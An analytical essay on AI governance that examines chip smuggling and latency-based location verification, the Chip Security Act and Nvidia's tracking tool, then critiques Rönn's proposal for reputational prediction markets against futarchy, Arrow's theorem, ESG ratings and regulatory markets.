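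### Smuggled chips

A supplier's refusal to sell has little effect if the buyer can get the same chip from a smuggler. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described a market in Shenzhen where vendors openly sold restricted Nvidia chips, and contrasted it with a 2025 statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) put the number smuggled at tens of thousands a year. In March 2026, according to Vucense (2026), American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Those charges are allegations, but *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the diversion of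 chips to China and other unauthorised countries "indisputable", though nobody knows how many are involved.

Officials therefore want a way to locate chips after they are sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message, which is harder for the owner to fake than the chip's own report of its position.

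A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built in by the manufacturer and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is unpredictable. The landmark measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip took *t* milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 200*t* km there and back, and the chip is at most 100*t* km away.

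If a landmark in Singapore receives the answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km if the signal travelled by fibre, or 600 km if it travelled by radio, which is about one and a half times as fast. Either distance rules out China. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds by fibre or 17 by radio, and a smuggler could delay its answer but couldn't make it arrive any sooner.

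A slow answer, however, proves little about a chip's location. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, a range that includes both Singapore and Shenzhen, and the delay may only be due to a congested network. Regulators therefore need landmarks close to where chips are supposed to be. They also need the key to stay secret, because a smuggler who extracted it could have a computer in Singapore answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.

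CSET judged this method, backed by physical inspections, the most robust and feasible of those it compared. It would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost. CSET's researchers also warned that location checks have significant shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention.

### Congress and Nvidia

The Chip Security Act would require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group later introduced a House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips.

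*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose location signals or settle for "periodic" inspections instead. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

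That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

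The Chip Security Act's fate depends on the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. In mid-November negotiators were still considering whether to include the Act, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

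Nvidia acted before they finished. In December 2025 it had announced an optional monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, and on 30 November 2026 it made the tool compulsory for emerging cloud providers outside the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. A small program on the customer's servers reports the chips' condition and inventory, and the system combines this with signal delays to estimate where the chips are. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a single very large data centre held in 2024.

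This is the closest a supplier has yet come to acting as a governance node, because Nvidia, which developers can hardly avoid, has set conditions on some of its customers. But Nvidia said it wanted to support efforts by Congress and the government to tighten controls, and Huang was due to face House members the next day. The episode suggests that suppliers will act under government pressure. It is weaker evidence that they would act to protect their reputation, or against a large American customer.

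Supporters and analysts also disagree about who should do the checking. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, praises it for letting companies run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET has the better argument, because a company that finds smuggled chips may be exposing one of its own customers.

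### Rönn's own company

Lucid Computing, which Rönn co-founded, sells this kind of checking. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) describes a firm of 15 people, incorporated in December 2024, with a registry of AI chips and a network of landmarks to locate them. The firm also issues "AI Passports", digital receipts that record which model did a piece of work, on what hardware, and whether it passed a set of policy checks. The receipts rely on *attestation*, a feature of modern chips in which the processor computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with its built-in key. If a company tested one model and then ran another, the fingerprint would change. Lucid also rents out computing power, so customers can get the machines and the receipts together.

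Lucid closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies. The investors included Juniper Ventures, Lionheart Ventures and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. A French property-media group paid $249,992 for 0.24% of the shares, which implies a company value of about $104 million.

Rönn would therefore have a commercial interest in laws that require chip verification. He also co-wrote the *AI Assurance Tech Report*, which projects that technologies for making AI safer will become a $270 billion market within a few years. His book came out three months before Lucid was incorporated, so he didn't invent his argument for governance nodes to sell the product. Still, CSET's more guarded assessment is a better guide than his to how well the checks would work. CSET's proposal for a third-party operator would also suit a firm like Lucid.

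### What chip checks can't reach

A registry covers only enrolled chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, Lucid's researchers acknowledge that their system can't find a secret cluster that never joined. Smugglers can take a chip offline, but the missing response is a clue. If an exporter has sold 10,000 chips and only 9,400 respond, inspectors know to ask about the other 600. The checks work better when an owner wants to prove something. For instance, two states in a trust dilemma might enrol their large data centres voluntarily.

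Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. A company in one country can rent chips in another, and those chips will still pass every location check. To restrain developers themselves, suppliers would have to control what the chips do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses hardware that limits how many AI chips an owner can link together. Rönn wants locks that stop a chip from training any uncertified model above a certain size. Such a lock could restrict American laboratories as much as Chinese ones, but someone would have to decide which models to certify, and whoever controlled the locks would have some of the central power that Rönn set out to avoid.

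Even perfect locks would come too late for models that anyone can already download. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, but running or adapting a finished one takes far fewer. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights (the numbers learned in training) of its model Kimi K2, and it has released later Kimi models the same way. American controls may have delayed Moonshot, but they didn't stop it from building these models, and no supplier can recall the copies. Suppliers could still limit how many copies people run at once and slow the training of later models.

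## Could reputational markets tell suppliers whom to refuse?

A chipmaker that wants to turn away reckless customers has to know who they are. Rönn proposes using prediction markets to identify them, rather than leaving the decision to a government or a ratings agency. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on an oil spill sells for 8 cents, traders put the chance of a spill at about 8%. Anyone with good reason to think the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Macey and Enriques (2026) call the information in these prices the main social product of prediction markets, which don't finance companies as stock markets do.

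In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes using such markets to choose government policies. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. They would place separate bets on welfare if the policy passed and if it failed, and the exchange would cancel the bets for whichever case didn't happen. The policy would become law if traders clearly expected welfare to be higher with it than without it. Rönn borrows this split between voting on values and betting on facts for his *reputational markets*, which would combine many forecasts into a score of how much good or harm an organisation is likely to do.

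### From values to a score

Everyone who registers would first take a survey on what they value for its own sake. Rönn cites Greenberg's survey of more than 2,100 people, in which 37% rated personal agency as very important but only 19% gave high importance to reducing global suffering. Participants would then propose ways to measure what they value, such as the Freedom House index for freedom. Rönn wants several measures for each value to guard against Goodhart's law. A company might persuade people to report better health, but life expectancy and disease rates would be harder to fake. The combined answers would determine how much weight each outcome gets.

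Traders would then forecast how an organisation will affect those outcomes. Rönn's example is a company called BigOil Inc. Multiplying each possible result for 2025 by its probability and adding up gives 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1,053 lost years of healthy life. Rönn weights each million tonnes at 5% and each thousand years at 10%, so the score is:

0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1 = 0.015 + 0.1053 = 0.1203

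The arithmetic is right, but the sum counts harm, so a higher number is worse, whereas Rönn otherwise treats low scores as bad. A minus sign would fix that. The weights are a bigger problem. They make 1,000 years of healthy life equal to 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and nobody can get that exchange rate by asking people how much they care about health and nature. They also depend on the units, so if someone counted BigOil's emissions in thousands of tonnes and left the weight at 5%, the score would jump from 0.12 to 15.1.

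Large companies also score worse just because they are large. If BigOil split into ten equal firms, each would score 0.012, but their total emissions would be the same. Dividing by sales would be a reasonable correction for oil but a bad one for AI, because selling ten times as much doesn't entitle a developer to ten times the risk of a catastrophe.

Most of BigOil's carbon figure comes from one unlikely outcome. Rönn supposes a 5% chance that emissions exceed 5 million tonnes, which accounts for at least 0.25 million of the 0.3 million tonnes. The score therefore depends heavily on how well traders judge rare events, and Hanson acknowledges that betting markets seem to misprice long shots when trading is expensive.

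### Making the score matter

To give companies a reason to care, Rönn would lower the score of anyone who deals with a low scorer. In his example, TSMC cuts off a customer called Irresponsible AI Inc. The customer's whole safety team resigns, and reporters reveal that it rushed out its latest model. Traders raise their estimate of the chance that it will enable a major terrorist attack, and its score falls. ASML then presses TSMC to drop the customer, because dealing with a low-scoring TSMC would hurt ASML's own score and could cost it the pension fund money it needs to develop new machines. Once cut off, Irresponsible AI has to reform or lose to more careful competitors.

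On The Jim Rutt Show, Rönn compared this to nesting dolls. Each company cares only because the next one does, so somebody at the centre must have their own reason to care. He suggests pension funds, which manage $51 trillion in OECD countries and need the world to be in good shape when their members retire.

Rönn gives no rule for how much of a customer's bad score a supplier should inherit, and the effect on companies further up the chain depends on that share. Suppose Irresponsible AI has a harm score of 10. If suppliers and investors each inherit a tenth, TSMC's score rises by 1, ASML's by 0.1, and that of a fund that owns ASML shares by 0.01, which the fund would hardly notice. If they inherit nine tenths, the fund's score rises by 7.3, but then nearly every large company would have a terrible score, because large companies deal with almost everyone.

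Pension funds also have little leverage over ASML. ASML is very profitable and can pay for research out of its sales. If a fund sells its shares, another investor buys them and ASML loses no cash, although a lower share price would annoy its managers. TSMC is also one of ASML's largest customers, so ASML would lose a lot of revenue if it carried out its threat.

### Rutt's objections

Jim Rutt, who has followed prediction markets since about 2003, liked the proposal but asked how anyone would settle a bet that OpenAI will contribute to a terrorist attack. The attackers might have used another company's model, or OpenAI's model might have played only a tiny part. Rönn answered that police could find the chat log on the terrorist's computer, and that good ways of settling such bets would have to develop over time.

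A chat log would show that the attacker used the model, but not that the attack would have failed without it. Rönn also suggests side bets on who caused what, but somebody would have to settle those too. He likes reputational markets because no central body would decide what is true, yet whoever settles the bets would have much of that power.

Many bets would also need data that only the company has. Rönn would let traders vote on which documents would most change their forecasts. A company that published them would get a temporary boost, and one that refused would face a penalty that grew as the settlement date approached. Rutt proposed a side bet on whether the company would publish enough to settle the main bet. If it didn't, traders in the main market would get refunds.

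The penalty works only if it hurts the company more than disclosing the truth would. Suppose traders expect a harm score of 0.12, but managers know it is really 0.5. Disclosure would raise the expected score by 0.38, so managers will keep quiet unless the penalty is greater than that. Refunds make silence even safer, because a trader who correctly suspects a higher score earns nothing by betting on it.

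Rutt's most damaging objection was to the overall score. Rönn wanted several competing markets and thought their scores would converge in a healthy system, as bookmakers' odds on a football match do. Rutt pointed out that odds converge because of arbitrage. If one bookmaker charges 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if Arsenal wins, and another charges 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, a gambler can buy both for 90 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. Gamblers will do this until the gap closes. But if two markets score OpenAI differently because their participants want different things, no event will prove either wrong, and nobody can profit from the gap.

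Rönn conceded this and said that people would, to some degree, have to trust the wisdom of crowds. That is a weak reply, because averaging many guesses works only when there is a right answer for the errors to scatter around.

He had raised a related difficulty himself, Arrow's impossibility theorem. Suppose three people rank health, freedom and nature:

| | Ranks highest | Ranks second | Ranks lowest |
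|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | Health | Freedom | Nature |
| **Ben** | Freedom | Nature | Health |
| **Carla** | Nature | Health | Freedom |

Two of the three prefer health to freedom, two prefer freedom to nature, and two prefer nature to health, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single person dictates the result.

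Rönn admits that no method will be perfect. He suggests, among other things, asking for quantities, as health economists do when they ask how many years of full health someone would give up to cure their blindness. This avoids Arrow's theorem, which is about rankings, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who gives nature 100 points and everything else zero has more influence over nature's weight than someone who answers honestly. The survey also reaches only people who register, and BigOil could encourage all its employees to sign up.

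### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts can influence the events they predict. According to Santa Clara University's *When the Future Becomes a Trade*, betting odds in the 2024 American election affected donors' decisions. A reputational market is meant to influence the events it forecasts, which makes its prices hard to interpret.

Suppose Irresponsible AI has a 20% chance of enabling an attack if TSMC supplies it with chips and a 2% chance if TSMC refuses. Suppose also that TSMC refuses whenever the market price implies a risk above 10%. If the price is 20 cents, TSMC refuses and the real risk is 2%, but if the price is 2 cents, TSMC sells the chips and the risk is 20%, so both prices are wrong. Traders who correctly warn of the danger lose money if TSMC listens to them.

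Called-off bets, as in futarchy, are the obvious way out. Traders would bet separately on an attack if TSMC supplies the company and on an attack if it refuses. But as Dynomight, a blogger, argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, such bets reveal correlations, which don't tell anyone what a decision would cause. Suppose the risk of an attack depends on the company as follows:

| | Reckless company | Careful company |
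|---|---|---|
| **TSMC supplies chips** | 30% | 2% |
| **TSMC refuses** | 15% | 1% |

Refusing halves the risk in both cases. But suppose TSMC knows which companies are reckless and refuses only those, while traders can't tell which ones are. Traders will then put the risk at 15% if TSMC refuses, since a refusal would mean the company is reckless, and at 2% if TSMC supplies it. Anyone who took these prices at face value would conclude that refusing chips makes an attack more likely.

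Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that this bias appears when a decision depends on information that isn't yet in the price. He would let people with inside knowledge trade, and have decision makers announce the time of a decision just before making it. Making some decisions at random would also remove the bias. These remedies might work for a legislature voting on a bill, but they suit Rönn's suppliers less well, because each can drop a customer at any time and hardly any would refuse chips at random to keep a forecast unbiased.

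AI companies also have a reason to manipulate a score that decides who gets chips. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) describes a participant who waits for traders to reach an accurate forecast and then distorts it. Suppose an attack contract is worth 5 cents, and Irresponsible AI can push the price down to 1 cent by selling 10 million contracts at an average of 3 cents. It should expect to lose 2 cents on each contract, or $200,000 in total, which is trivial if it saves a chip supply worth billions.

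Hanson's general answer to mispricing is that other traders can profit by correcting it. This is a good answer for a busy market, but Macey and Enriques note that prediction markets have so far had too little trading to be of much use for managing risk, and a market on one company's conduct would probably have even less. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines such attacks on cryptocurrency projects and concludes that the projects still need human reviewers.

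### Betting on disaster

Reputational markets would be worst at forecasting the disasters that Rönn fears most. Nobody can collect on a contract that pays out if humanity goes extinct, so it is worthless to a trader however high the risk. Prices would also understate the risk of smaller catastrophes that could destroy the exchange. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, but the exchange would survive to pay the winners in only one case out of ten, a $1 contract is worth 1 cent, implying a risk of 1%.

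Traders could bet on warning signs instead, such as a failed safety test or a stolen model, if somebody knows which ones matter. Researchers have also designed markets for questions whose answers nobody can ever check. But *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that these elicit honest forecasts only if all traders start from the same beliefs and differ just in the evidence they have seen since. People who argue about extinction from AI often start from different beliefs.

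Betting on terrorism is also politically toxic. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency was planning a Policy Analysis Market, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) describe in *Prediction Markets*. It might have offered contracts on Egypt's economic growth or the withdrawal of American troops from a country. According to Westenberg's *Why prediction markets are a sure sign that our civilisation is in decay*, traders could also have bet on assassinations and terror attacks, and the project ended within 24 hours of two senators publicizing the details. Critics find such bets distasteful, and they can reasonably worry that someone able to cause an attack could profit by betting on it.

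### Lessons from sustainability ratings

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings are the closest thing to a large-scale test of Rönn's idea. He considers the ratings a failure, partly because the agencies disagree so much. He reports an average correlation of 54% between different agencies' ratings, compared with 94% to 96% for credit ratings, and blames opaque weightings. For example, he says Sustainalytics gives greenhouse gas emissions 24 times the weight that Refinitiv does.

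The 54% is correct. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies and found an average correlation of 0.54, with pairs ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. They put the figure for credit ratings at 99%, higher than Rönn does. But they found that differences in weighting explained only 6% of the disagreement. Another 38% arose because agencies covered different topics, and 56% because they measured the same topic differently. For instance, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.

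So agreeing on values would do little to make scores converge. Betting would help with part of the measurement problem, because traders with money at stake have a reason to predict the court cases accurately. Berg and colleagues found that agencies which liked a company overall tended to score it higher in every category, and a trader who did the same would lose money. But somebody would still have to decide whether to measure court cases or staff turnover, and the decision could differ between Rönn's competing markets.

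Rönn also cites ESG ratings as proof that pension funds can make companies care about a score. He credits the funds with getting investors who manage 90% of the world's assets to sign the UN's Principles for Responsible Investment. But signing principles takes little effort, and several investor coalitions with more specific climate goals got into trouble soon after his book came out.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak but began losing them after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). It closed on 3 October 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some American lawmakers had accused its members of breaching antitrust rules. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its work in January 2025, soon after BlackRock left. It returned in February 2026 with more than 250 members,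 down from over 325. ESG Dive reported that the initiative's new commitment no longer mentions reaching net zero by 2050.

Pension funds have been more steadfast than banks. Their coalition with insurers, the Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance, had 87 members managing $9.2 trillion at the time of the UN climate conference in November 2025. It was still campaigning in June 2026, according to UNEP FI's *Latest News and Press Releases*. This partly supports Rönn's choice of pension funds as the anchor. But even with insurers included, the alliance manages less than a fifth of the $51 trillion he counts for pension funds alone. ESG Post's *Dutch pension fund exits net-zero alliance* reports that several funds have left, including the Church of England Pensions Board. The funds that stayed could not stop their bankers and asset managers from retreating.

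Rönn's plan could be especially vulnerable to antitrust complaints. ESG Post reported in *NZAM relaunches with 250+ asset managers after revising climate commitment* that Republican-led states sued several large asset managers over alleged "climate cartels". Suppliers that agreed to deny a company chips would be coordinating much more directly than banks that set climate targets. They would probably be legally safer if each read a public score and decided independently, but each would then bear its lost sales alone.

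Rönn offers his own company, Normative, as further evidence that pressure travels along supply chains. Through its Carbon Network, launched in late 2023, clients had invited an average of 19 suppliers each to manage their emissions on Normative's platform. That figure does not measure how many suppliers accepted or how much any of them cut their emissions.

### Regulators, insurers and auditors

No one appears to have tried a reputational market of the kind Rönn describes, with a survey of values, a combined score and penalties for business partners, but some of the parts exist. According to Butter's *Futarchy today* (2024), the cryptocurrency project MetaDAO makes decisions with conditional markets based on the price of its token. In 2025 the exchange Kalshi let people bet on whether the chief executive of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel would keep her job until the new year, and Digitalis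 counted more than 77,000 transactions. That market gave a public estimate of her chances, but it didn't measure whether she or her company did any harm.

Like Rönn, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield hopes that competition can improve oversight. She developed the idea of regulatory markets with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In the version that Hadfield (2026) sets out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, a government sets the outcomes it wants, for example that an AI model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon. It then licenses several private regulators, which compete to find the best tests and rules for achieving those outcomes. Every AI developer has to hire one of these regulators and obey it, or face penalties.

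Developers would look for the most lenient regulator, and Hadfield accepts that companies could capture private regulators as they do public ones. She argues that the danger is probably no greater, because a regulator that fails to deliver the required outcomes loses its licence and all its customers, though this depends on the government noticing the failure. Her scheme has two advantages over Rönn's, since elected politicians set the goals and the law gives companies a reason to meet them without relying on pension funds. However, Rönn's market needs no legislation to start and could cover companies in any country, which matters if governments are racing each other.

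Suppliers could also rely on insurers and auditors when deciding whom to refuse. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has good reason to estimate the risk carefully and charge reckless companies more, though no insurer could cover an existential catastrophe. An auditor can inspect records and test models that outside traders never see. Suppliers could use prediction markets for narrower questions whose answers can be checked, such as how many serious security breaches a developer will have next year.
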